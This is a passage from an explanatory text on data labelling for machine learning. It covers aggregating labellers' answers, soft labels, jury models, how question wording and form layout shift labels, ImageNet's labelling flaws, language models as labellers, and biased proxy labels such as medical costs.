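| 4 | no | no | no | no | yes | not |
| 5 | no | no | no | yes | no | not |
| 6 | no | no | yes | no | no | not |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | no | no | not |

The first step is to guess the true labels, and the majority vote is a good enough guess. By that vote, comments 1 to 3 are insults and the rest are harmless.

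Next it estimates each labeller's error rates as if the guess were correct. A and B each answered yes to all three insults and one of the four harmless comments. C, D and E each answered yes to two of the insults and one of the harmless comments. In such a small table some rates would be 0 or 1, so we add one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to each labeller's answers for each kind of comment. A and B then each have a 4/5 chance of answering yes to an insult and a 2/6 chance of answering yes to a harmless comment. For C, D and E the chances are 3/5 and 2/6.

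The third step uses these rates to guess the labels again. If comment 7 is an insult, the chance of its five answers is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.041. If it is harmless, the chance is 0.033. Three of the seven comments are insults according to the first guess, so the new probability that comment 7 is one is

$$\frac{\tfrac37 \times 0.041}{\tfrac37 \times 0.041 + \tfrac47 \times 0.033} \approx 0.48$$

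The method then repeats the second and third steps, counting comment 7 as 0.48 of an insult. This makes A and B look more accurate and the other three less so. The probability that the comment is an insult rises to 0.69 in the second round and 0.79 in the third, and settles at about 0.88. A and B outweigh the other three because they were never in the minority on any other comment. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which applied the method to hate-speech labels for TikTok, needed about 50 rounds for its 1,200 items.

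The method assumes that every comment has one true answer, that each labeller's error rates are the same for all comments, and that labellers err independently. A and B might just share a strict taste. The 0.88 is the probability that the true answer is "insult", not the share of people who would call the comment one. If a population were divided on a comment, the method would still treat one side as correct and count everyone on the other side as less reliable.

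### When is it better to keep every answer?

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, work out what a project loses by training on majority votes. In their basic model, a list of numbers $x$ describes each item, and every labeller answers yes with probability

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^\star \cdot x}}$$

where $\theta^\star$ is a list of weights that all the labellers share. The score $\theta^\star \cdot x$ is zero for an item that splits them evenly. Cheng and colleagues fit this formula once to all $m$ answers per item and once to the majority votes, and ask what weights each fit converges on.

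Training on all the answers recovers $\theta^\star$, while training on majority votes gives weights that are in the right proportions but too large by a factor that grows like $\sqrt m$. If a share $q$ of answers to an item are yes, the number of yes votes among $m$ labellers exceeds half by $m(q - \tfrac12)$ on average, and chance moves the count by about $\sqrt m/2$. The ratio of the two is about $2\sqrt m\,(q-\tfrac12)$, so even when opinion leans only slightly one way, the majority's answer becomes more predictable as $m$ grows. For example, when $q$ is 0.6, the score is 0.41, but a majority of 25 labellers votes yes 85% of the time, which corresponds to a score of 1.70, about four times as large.

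Anyone who knew the number of labellers and the exact form of the probability curve could correct for this. A dataset of only majority votes usually doesn't include that information. Cheng and colleagues prove that it can't be recovered from the votes, because different combinations of curve and number of labellers can produce exactly the same majority labels.

A model also learns more from all the answers than from majority votes. In the standard case, with $m$ labels per item, the variance of the estimated direction of the weights (how much it would vary from one training set to another) is proportional to $1/m$ with all the answers and $1/\sqrt m$ with majority votes. Going from one label per item to 25 therefore divides the variance by 25 with all the answers, but only by about five with majority votes. Majority votes lose information because a large group will nearly always give the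 same label to a comment that 70% of people call an insult and one that 95% do. Only comments close to an even split still provide information about the weights, and fewer comments are close enough as $m$ grows. Majority voting loses little if people are almost evenly split on nearly all the items.

The advantage of training on all the answers depends on having the right formula for how people answer. If some labellers are much more careful than others, or the curve has a different shape from the one assumed, the variance from training on all the answers stops falling as labellers are added. With majority votes, the variance keeps falling at the slower rate, though the probabilities remain overconfident. A project that needs only yes-or-no decisions and knows little about its labellers therefore has a good reason to use majority votes. If it can estimate each labeller's reliability well,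 adding those estimates to the formula restores the faster rate.

Small experiments supported the predictions. One used 108 photos of two similar species of blue bird, each photo with 39 labels. Training on all the labels gave lower classification error and better calibration than training on the majority vote. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small pictures with about 50 labels each, the two methods hardly differed, because the labellers were unanimous on more than 80% of the pictures. The methods did differ on the 441 pictures where at most 90% of the labellers agreed.

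In every version of the theory, though, labellers differ only in how reliably they apply the same weights. The theory doesn't cover two groups with different weights, such as one that minds swearing and one that minds condescension.

### Soft labels

The simplest way to keep all the answers is to train on a *soft label*, the share of labellers who gave each answer. If every comment has the same number of answers, this minimises the same loss as training on each answer separately, because the average cross-entropy over a comment's answers depends only on the shares.

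*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025) compared soft labels with majority votes on three datasets. It used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* to measure how far the model's probabilities were from the share of labellers who chose each label. The divergence is zero when the two are identical.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Divergence, majority vote | Divergence, soft labels | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, soft labels |
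|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 51.8% | 55.3% |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Difficult CIFAR-10H pictures | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 78.5% | 78.1% |

Singh and colleagues report that soft-label training reduced divergence by 32% on average, but that is the figure for the pictures alone. The three reductions are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. Soft-label training minimises divergence directly, so a reduction is unsurprising. The more interesting results are that accuracy did not fall and that the models' uncertainty followed the labellers' more closely, with the correlation on the inference task rising from 0.13 to 0.28.

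Collecting several labels per item can also improve a model by correcting wrong labels. To separate this effect from the benefit of soft labels, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, collected about six new labels per image for handwritten digits and for artificial blends of two digits. The new majority label differed from the original for about a third of the blends. On blends that the new labellers agreed about, switching to the new majority labels raised accuracy by 9 to 15 points, and soft labels added another 4 to 7. On blends they disagreed about, the new majority labels added at most 4.4 points and soft labels 4.4 to 6.3. Soft labels also roughly halved the divergence on the disputed blends, so six labels per image were enough for a clear benefit. However, the study used simple pictures and small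 networks.

A model can learn the labellers' shares from single labels. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10H with one label per picture, drawn again from the labellers' answers at the start of every pass through the data. If 70% of labellers answered "cat", the picture was labelled "cat" in about 70% of the passes. On average, this pushes the parameters in the same direction as the soft label does. With about 50 labels per picture, the two methods gave nearly identical results. The cross-entropy against the labellers' shares was 0.505 with sampled labels and 0.510 with soft labels, compared with 0.728 with majority votes.

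When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used only five labels per picture, sampling gave a slightly lower cross-entropy than soft labels, 0.560 against 0.586. With ten labels the figures were 0.549 and 0.579. One possible reason is that a share based on so few answers is often wrong, and a network that sees a different label each time can't fit the wrong share so exactly. They ran each comparison only five times, too few for any single one to be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Keeping each sampled label for 50 passes, instead of drawing a new one each time, raised the cross-entropy from 0.503 to 0.669.

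### Disputed comments remain difficult

Soft labels rarely change what a model decides. On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues trained one model on majority votes and another on soft labels, and both had an overall accuracy of 69.1%. Both matched the majority label on about 80% of the posts that labellers agreed on and 58% of the posts they disagreed on. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training methods can't fix this and that projects need to change how they collect labels.

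Some of that drop is unavoidable, however good the model. Suppose a share $q$ of people would call a comment an insult, and three labellers split two to one. The chance that the two are the ones who chose "insult" is

$$\frac{3q^2(1-q)}{3q^2(1-q)+3q(1-q)^2} = q$$

If $q$ is 0.6, even a model given the true share could match the majority on only 60% of such split votes. The formula doesn't apply exactly to HateXplain, which has three possible answers, but 58% may be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

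Bazaid and Zubiaga compared soft labels with majority votes for two language models, each in four settings, and also found no clear change in the quality of the decisions. Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the labellers' shares on disputed comments in seven of the eight comparisons, but took them further away on unanimous comments in six. This is what would happen if the models had become less confident on every comment. None of the models could reliably pick out the disputed comments. The best one ranked a disputed comment above a unanimous one 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

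Having only three labels per text is also part of the problem here. If 70% of people would call a comment an insult, three random labellers will all agree 37% of the time, so many contested comments look settled. *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a sarcasm dataset with three labels per text, gives 83.9% of its texts a soft label of exactly 0 or 1, and some of that agreement must be due to chance. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* offers a modest remedy by adding one imaginary vote for each side, so that three yes votes out of three give a soft label of 0.8 rather than 1.

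Unreliable shares for individual comments matter less in training than in testing, because in training the model learns from many similar comments. When a test compares the model's prediction with the share for one comment, a mismatch could come from a bad prediction or from an unlucky draw of three labellers.

Soft labels can help when the majority vote removes most examples of a category. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) trained models to find arguments with an unstated part. Labellers often disagreed about the subtle ones, and majority votes tended to mark those as containing no such argument. The model trained on soft labels found 70.6% of the subtle ones, compared with 60.8% for the model trained on majority votes, although their training objectives also differed in other ways.

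### Modelling each labeller

A soft label records how many people disagreed but not who they were. To keep track of who gave which answer, a project can give the model one output per labeller. The outputs share a network that processes the comment, and each output trains only on its own labeller's answers.

This is of little use if the project then averages the outputs. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model with 106 outputs and averaged them. On disputed posts whose majority label was "offensive", its accuracy was 24.5%, compared with 45.4% for a model trained on majority votes. However, when it was wrong about a post on the border between hate speech and offensiveness, its average confidence was lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.71 for the majority-vote model.

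*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the person who runs the system choose whose answers count. The model is trained on 107,620 social media comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 people who also stated their gender, race, politics and other characteristics. It learns to predict how each of these people would rate a new comment, from 0 (not toxic) to 4. A moderator then chooses the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws 100 juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and takes the median of those averages.

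An ordinary classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average, with an average error of 1.12 for Black labellers and 0.83 for Asian labellers. The jury model reduced these group errors to 0.65 and 0.62, and the overall error to 0.61. A version given labellers' groups but not their identities reduced the overall error only to 0.81. So group membership accounts for less than a third of the improvement, and the rest comes from learning how individuals differ. This fits the earlier evidence from *Annotators with Attitudes* that beliefs can matter more than race.

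Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to choose juries, and analysed 16 of these juries. On average, they had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of labellers, which was 74% White. The juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on more divisive comments. Two random labellers disagreed 46.4% of the time about a comment whose decision changed and 37.2% of the time about the others.

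Suppose 30% of the forum's labellers belong to a group that a comment mocks. Of these, 90% call the comment an insult, as do 30% of the other labellers. The overall share is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.48, so with a threshold of one half the comment stays up. If the forum instead draws half its labellers from the group, the share is 0.60 and the comment comes down, even though nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake.

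### Should a project keep the disagreement?

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that reducing several answers to one throws away useful information. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right. A single answer makes sense for whether a picture contains a bird, where nearly everyone agrees, but often not for whether a comment is toxic. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, who argue for a "perspectivist turn", go further and want to preserve different views in more objective tasks too.

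The usual objection is that some of the variation is error. Plank accepts this and considers separating error from real disagreement an open problem. A project that keeps every label will train its model partly on mistakes, and as the flip-rate calculations showed, random mistakes pull the predicted probabilities towards the middle. Test questions and repeated items can catch careless labellers. They are less help with a careful labeller who has misunderstood the instructions, because that person's labels will look just like those of someone with an unusual opinion.

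This is a reason not to trust every answer, but a weak reason to discard individual answers. A project that stores them can later take a majority vote, run Dawid and Skene's method or leave out an unreliable labeller. If it stores only the majority answer, it can't recover the individual ones. The extra storage costs almost nothing, but extra labels cost money, and detailed records about labellers put their privacy at risk.

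Keeping every view still doesn't settle which one to act on, because the comment either stays up or comes down. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats combining labels as a problem of social choice, the theory of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Majority voting, one rule for doing this, gives power to whoever happened to take the job. A jury makes the choice visible, but Gordon and colleagues concede that a moderator could use it to exclude a group on purpose, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. Recruiting more labellers from groups targeted by insults also burdens them, because they have to read abuse about themselves all day.

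Letting an AI system decide still means favouring some labellers' judgements over others'. Bazaid and Zubiaga also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, giving it the labellers' definition of sexism and a few examples. On the Moroccan comments, it agreed 83% to 85% of the time with the two labellers who called more than half of the comments sexist, and 73% with the one who called about a third sexist. In all three dialects, its false alarms included religious advice about modest dress, much of which all three labellers had considered acceptable.

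The purpose of a forum's rule can narrow the choice of labellers. If the rule exists to stop people from driving others away, the opinions of those who might leave should count for more than those of a random crowdworker. If it exists to apply a written policy consistently, the moderators who wrote the policy are better judges, and disagreement among them is a reason to rewrite the policy.

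## How do the wording of the question and the layout of the form change the model?

The forum could ask its labellers whether a comment contains an insult or whether it breaks the rule against insults. Experiments with similar pairs of questions suggest that labellers will answer the two differently, even though the rule bans only insults, and that models trained on the two sets of answers will also differ.

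### Reporting a feature or judging a violation

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple rules. An item breaks a rule if it has any of three features.

| Rule | Banned features |
|---|---|
| Dress code | A lot of bare skin; text or pictures on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meals | A lot of sugar; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
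| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar characteristics; threats; obscene language |

The researchers gathered 2,000 photos or comments for each rule and recruited workers on Mechanical Turk. For each item, 20 workers reported which of the three features it had, without seeing the rule. If a worker reported at least one feature, the researchers recorded that worker's label as "violation". Another 20 workers read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their decision.

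The answers from people who only reported features led to more violations under all four rules. On average, the gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two sets of answers differed by more than chance would easily explain for 37.8% of the meals, but only 3.5% of the comments. The share was 63% among meals on which the people reporting features had disagreed with each other.

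Part of the gap could come from errors adding up across features. If people wrongly tick each absent feature 5% of the time, an item with none of the three will get the label "violation" 14% of the time, because one wrong tick is enough. But this can't explain why, for 11 of the 12 features, the people who judged violations were also less likely to report the feature itself.

The rule may instead have given people useful context. A skirt may look shorter to someone who knows that it is for the office. To check this, Balagopalan and colleagues asked another group to report features after giving them context, such as that the clothes should suit an office or school. This group's labels still differed from the violation judgements under all four rules. The added context made no clear difference to the feature reports for meals and dogs, but for comments it raised the share with a clear difference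 from about 4% to 10%.

The researchers then trained neural networks on each kind of label and tested them on new items, using the violation judgements as the correct answers. Under every rule, the networks trained on feature labels were less accurate and found more violations where there were none. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from randomly flipping 20% to 40% of the training labels or throwing away 50% to 95% of the training data.

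A model usually does better on the kind of label it was trained on, so only the size of this effect is informative. The comparison with random flips also makes it sound larger than it is, because a model can tolerate many of those. Still, the choice of question mattered more than some choices that get far more attention. On the forum comments, training a small language model on violation judgements instead of feature labels raised its accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model and keeping the feature labels raised it by 2.1%. (Results on the comments varied a good deal between training runs.)

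Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Wrongly calling a dog large only misdescribes a photo, but wrongly finding a violation could harm the dog's owner. The researchers tested two other explanations and found no support for either. Asking whether an item complied with the rule rather than broke it made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict. They did not vary the penalty for breaking a rule, which would have tested their own explanation more directly.

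If they are right, violation labels already reflect the labellers' own view of how bad a false alarm is. Suppose a labeller is 60% sure that a comment is an insult and considers a wrongful accusation twice as bad as a missed insult. By the cost rule, the labeller should find a violation only when at least 67% sure, and so answers "no violation", but would have said that the comment probably contains an insult if asked that instead. If the forum then raises its own threshold because false alarms are harmful, it counts that harm twice.

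The sample and setup limit how far the result extends. All the labellers lived in the United States or Canada and had approval ratings above 98% on Mechanical Turk. The researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so borderline cases were probably more common than they would be on a real forum. The rules were invented, and nobody faced a penalty. The gap could reverse where a miss is worse than a false alarm, such as when a school checks meals for nuts.

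### Whose standard should the labellers apply?

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish projects that invite labellers to give their own opinions from projects that make them all apply one written standard. Many projects never decide which approach they want. Röttger and colleagues argue that the resulting datasets are of little use for either purpose, because they neither survey people's opinions properly nor apply a single standard consistently.

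Sixty labellers, split at random into three groups of 20, all labelled the same 200 tweets. The table gives each group's agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers.

| Question | Instructions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None beyond the question | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 0.15 |
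| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 0.78 |

Asking about "criteria" made people agree more when they had detailed guidelines, but not when they had only a short definition. Those with the short definition seem to have fallen back on their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same tweets as people asked for their opinions. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a forum can't expect its labellers to apply its policy if the form contains only a one-sentence summary.

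The choice also affects how the forum should handle disagreement among labellers. If it wants opinions, it should keep the distribution of labels for each item and use many labellers from the population it cares about, perhaps dozens or hundreds per item. If it wants everyone to apply its policy, disagreement is a sign that a labeller needs retraining or that the guidelines need rewriting. Written guidelines also let the forum's members see the standard and object to it.

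The two teams use "descriptive" in different senses. For Röttger and colleagues, a descriptive question asks for the labeller's own opinion. For Balagopalan and colleagues, it asks whether a feature is present, without asking for a verdict. They count both of Röttger and colleagues' approaches as descriptive, because even a labeller with detailed guidelines reports whether a tweet is hate speech, not whether it breaks a rule. Combining the two distinctions gives the forum four possible questions.

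| | Labeller's own standard | The forum's written standard |
|---|---|---|
| Report a feature | "Do you find this comment insulting?" | "Does this comment contain an insult, as defined below?" |
| Judge a violation | "Should the forum remove this comment?" | "Does this comment break the rule below?" |

Neither team tried all four kinds of question on the same items. The kinds can also be hard to tell apart. For example, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" comes close to asking for a verdict.

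A forum that wants software to enforce its rule as a moderator would should probably use the question at the bottom right, with the full guidelines. If it wants to know which comments hurt its members, the question at the top left is better. Feature labels with a written definition are more practical when the rules are likely to change. If the forum bans both threats and obscene language, and later decides to allow swearing, it can work out new labels from the recorded features. If it had recorded only verdicts, it would have to label the comments again. The forum could also ask for a verdict first and the reasons afterwards, as Balagopalan and colleagues did.

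### Five layouts for the same two questions

The layout of the form can change the answers even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 people in the United States whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They gave everyone the same definitions and examples, but randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. In each layout, three people labelled each of the 3,000 tweets.

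| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

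The single screen produced the fewest labels in each category. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common layout in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks. People may have ticked the first box that seemed good enough and moved on, although they could tick both. Alternatively, seeing the two categories together may have made them think harder about the difference. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and the researchers regret not including a version with the boxes in the opposite order.

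In the last two layouts, each person went through up to 50 tweets and then saw them all again. Each category got fewer labels when it came second than when it came first, perhaps because people were tired or bored by then. Kern and colleagues mention fatigue as a possible cause but did not test for it.

The order of the items can also affect the labels. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a labeller who, after several very subjective texts in a row, tended to give the next ones lower subjectivity scores. Each labeller saw the texts in a different random order, so such effects should partly cancel out when several people label the same text. If everyone had seen the same order, the effect would be a systematic error.

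Kern and colleagues trained BERT separately on the labels from each layout, ten times per layout, and tested the models on 750 other tweets. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on positive labels and the accuracy on negative ones. On test labels pooled from all five layouts, the model trained on single-screen labels scored 77.2% for offensive language, and the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. For hate speech, the scores ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

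The layout used to collect the test labels often affected a model's score more than the layout used to collect its training labels. For example, models for hate speech scored highest on single-screen test labels, even when their training labels came from another layout.

This differs from the result of Balagopalan and colleagues, whose networks did better when the training and test questions matched. The size of the effects may explain the difference. Changing the question shifted the labels for meals and dogs by 15 to 20 points, and each item had 20 labels. Changing the layout shifted the share of hate speech by at most 6.7 points, and each tweet had three labels. A pattern that weak may be hard for a model to learn. Some layouts could also produce more erratic labels, which are harder for any model to predict.

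The models' predictions also suggest that only some of the differences between layouts carried over from the labels to the models. Kern and colleagues compared layouts using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect. For hate speech, the majority labels from different layouts agreed at 0.48 to 0.60, but the predictions of the models trained on them agreed at 0.75 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement between labels was probably due to chance in which three people labelled each tweet. Kern and colleagues couldn't measure how much, because they did not run the same layout twice with different people.

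For offensive language, the single-screen layout had a clearer effect. Predictions from the model trained on its labels agreed with those of the other four models at only 0.68 to 0.75, while the other four agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. No layout was clearly the best, so Kern and colleagues recommend using several in the same project. A model trained on the combined labels would converge on an average over the layouts, which at least depends less on any one of them.

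### How ImageNet got its labels

ImageNet, a much larger example, is a collection of more than a million pictures in 1,000 categories that researchers have used since about 2010 to train and compare image classifiers. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the pictures got their labels. ImageNet's creators began with the categories and searched the web for pictures of each one, using the search term as the picture's proposed label. Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw a description of one category and a grid of pictures, and selected every picture that contained an object of that kind. A picture stayed in the collection if enough workers selected it.

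Asking about one category at a time made the labelling manageable, since nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind. But the workers never chose between labels and didn't know what the other categories were. Someone asked whether a picture shows a "passenger car" may well say yes to a school bus, an example from the collection reported in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020). The same person would presumably have answered differently if "school bus" had been an option.

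Tsipras and colleagues tested the effect of the question on 10,000 of the pictures. They first asked the original question, but about several plausible labels for each picture. For nearly 40% of the pictures, people accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. When new labellers had to choose the main object from several labels shown together, they settled on far fewer labels. So the workers' votes had been a weak check on the search engines' mistakes.

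The procedure also kept only one label per picture. More than a fifth of the pictures that Tsipras and colleagues examined contained objects from at least two categories. In 650 of these 2,156 pictures, most people chose something other than the official label as the main object. For example, in many pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, people considered the military uniform more prominent.

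Models learned these patterns in the labelling. Most ImageNet pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are also ImageNet categories. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model which recognised every object perfectly, and picked one of the correct labels at random, would match the official label on about 30% of the "desktop computer" pictures. Two of the best models at the time matched it on 71%, so they had apparently learned to predict which of several correct labels ImageNet would record. Training with cross-entropy encourages this, although it doesn't help anyone who just wants to know what is in a picture.

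To correct the labels, Beyer and colleagues showed people up to eight possible labels at once and let them accept as many as applied. Five people judged each set, and the researchers combined their answers with Dawid and Skene's method. They did this only for the validation pictures. For the training set, they tried two changes that took less work. They removed the roughly 10% of pictures whose labels contradicted a strong model's predictions, and used a loss that treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question. With the original labels and loss, training a standard network for ten times as long lowered its accuracy on the corrected labels from 82.5% to 81.6%. With both changes, longer training raised it from 83.1% to 84.1%.

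Other teams have relabelled ImageNet since, and their results depend on their own procedures. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes efforts that range from hiring five crowdworkers to having a neural network relabel the training set. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues found that 33.3% of the validation pictures need more than one label, compared with 11% to 21.6% in four earlier projects. They attribute their higher figure to their original instructions, which told labellers to mark every object they could find.

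Volkov and colleagues later abandoned those instructions. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked, and the team decided to mark only what stands out at first sight. Other questions came up during the work, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The team had assumed that earlier research on ImageNet's problems would let them write reliable guidelines in advance. They now think labelling on this scale can't be done properly in one pass, because people discover the gaps in a definition only by applying it.

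### Does replacing people with AI remove the problem?

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form still affects the answers when the labeller is an AI system, which doesn't get bored and can keep 1,000 categories in view. They had seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and several Llama and Mistral models, label the 3,000 tweets that people had labelled in the layout experiment. All 12 versions of the task used the same definitions, but they varied in whether the model answered the two questions separately or together (and in which order), whether it got one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also had to state its confidence.

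Each model completed each version three times. Labels from repeated runs of the same version were very consistent, with a median kappa of 0.91. Between versions, the median fell to 0.76. Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the fall, because the comparison between versions used each model's most common answer over its three runs. A project that checks its AI labeller only by running the same version twice could therefore conclude that the labels are reliable and miss how much they depend on the form.

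Across all combinations of model and version, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of this variation came from the choice of model, with averages from 18.6% for GPT-5.4 to 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini. The usual margin of error for a sample of 3,000 tweets would be about ±1.7 percentage points, but it rose to ±17.7 points when Reiter and colleagues included the variation between runs, versions and models.

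The same change could have opposite effects on different models. Giving them six tweets at a time raised the share of tweets labelled as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. A form's effect on people doesn't predict its effect on an AI system either. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised it by 2.7 points for the language models. Among the versions without confidence scores, the models' labels varied 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech, though people and models did not get the same set of versions.

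Reiter and colleagues also conclude that a model's stated confidence can't show which labels would change under another version of the form. Their figures are slightly more favourable than that conclusion suggests. On average, stated confidence was only 5 to 6 points away from the actual rate of agreement with another version, compared with 16 to 22 points for agreement with an individual person. But stated confidence also depends on the form, and for offensive language labels it was 6.6 points lower on average when the same tweets came in groups of six.

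Wording also matters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) rephrased a prompt in several ways that were meant to keep its meaning. Replacing words with synonyms made little difference, but rearranging the clauses gave results that differed by 8 to 28 percentage points from those of the other phrasings. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that this sensitivity mainly affects tasks that call for interpretation, such as judging insults, and is less of a problem for tasks that depend on factual knowledge.

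Some patterns in the labels persist when the wording or layout changes. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), language models judged whether somebody had broken a rule. The cases varied in whether the act went against the rule's wording and whether it went against its purpose. Changing the prompt and the labels on the answer scale shifted the judgements, but both wording and purpose affected them in every version, as they do for people. An AI labeller may therefore rank comments sensibly under many prompts even if the share it calls insults varies. Such a ranking would be good enough to order a moderators' queue, but not for a bot that applies a fixed threshold.

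Labelling projects commonly have an AI system suggest labels and people check them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowdworkers, who marked the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Of the labels that GPT-4 proposed, 40% were chosen by a majority of the workers who could not see the proposals, and 81% to 87% by a majority of those who could. All five workers agreed on 8% of the proposed labels without suggestions and on 38% when the form had already highlighted them. The suggestions did not save time.

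GPT-4's suggestions changed what the data seemed to show. One theme, that people had based their vaccination decisions on data, appeared in 4 of 200 excerpts without suggestions and in 19 with them. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels it had influenced, its F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both misses and false alarms) was 0.79 instead of 0.47. The workers weren't experts and the themes were open to interpretation, so they may have been easy to sway. The trained labellers in the study by Volkov and colleagues were more sceptical, accepting or incorporating GPT-4o's answer about half the time on difficult pictures where it disagreed with them.

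Replacing people with an AI system does not remove the problem, and may make it worse for the trained model. Hundreds of people will read an unclear question in different ways, and some of those differences cancel out, but one AI system with one prompt will tend to apply the same reading to every comment. Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on their labels, but the experiments with weak teachers showed that a model learns such consistent errors most easily.

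An AI labeller makes it easy to try another version of the form. The forum could label a few hundred comments with several prompts and send its moderators the ones whose labels change. The moderators would probably find gaps in the guidelines more quickly this way than by reading comments at random. They should also check some of the comments whose labels stayed the same, because the labeller could miss the same sarcastic insult with every prompt.

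## What happens when the label stands in for something else?

Hand-labelling is slow, so the forum might prefer to use a record it already has. Readers can press a button to report a comment, and the forum could train a model to predict which comments get reported. A report is a *proxy label*, meaning that it records something related to the intended target but not the target itself. A feature label is also a proxy when the intended target is whether somebody broke a rule, as in the experiments of Balagopalan and colleagues. Similarly, a user's approval of a chatbot's answer is a proxy for how good the answer is.

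A proxy label can be perfectly accurate as a record, since a reader either pressed the button or didn't. The trouble lies in the gap between the record and the target. If $y$ is the target, $y'$ is the proxy and $x$ is what the model can see of an item, training with squared loss or cross-entropy makes the model converge on

$$E[y' \mid x] = E[y \mid x] + E[y'-y \mid x]$$

The last term is the average gap for items with the same inputs. If this average is the same for every item, all the predictions shift by the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. If the inputs help predict the gap, the model learns the gap along with the target.

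Suppose readers report 80% of insults and 10% of harmless comments in busy threads, but only 20% of insults and 2% of harmless comments in quiet ones. A busy-thread comment with a 10% chance of being an insult then has a 17% chance of being reported, while a quiet-thread comment with a 50% chance of being an insult has an 11% chance. A model that predicted reports perfectly would put the busy-thread comment first in the moderators' queue, even though the quiet-thread comment is more likely to be an insult.

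### Health costs in place of illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex needs. They use commercial risk scores to help choose the patients, and by industry estimates these scores cover roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used score for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

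The label for this score was each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, taken from insurance claims, so no labeller was involved. The inputs were the previous year's claims, without the patient's race.

The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia were also worse.

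The reason is that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination. Whatever the causes, a model that predicts costs accurately will give Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients.

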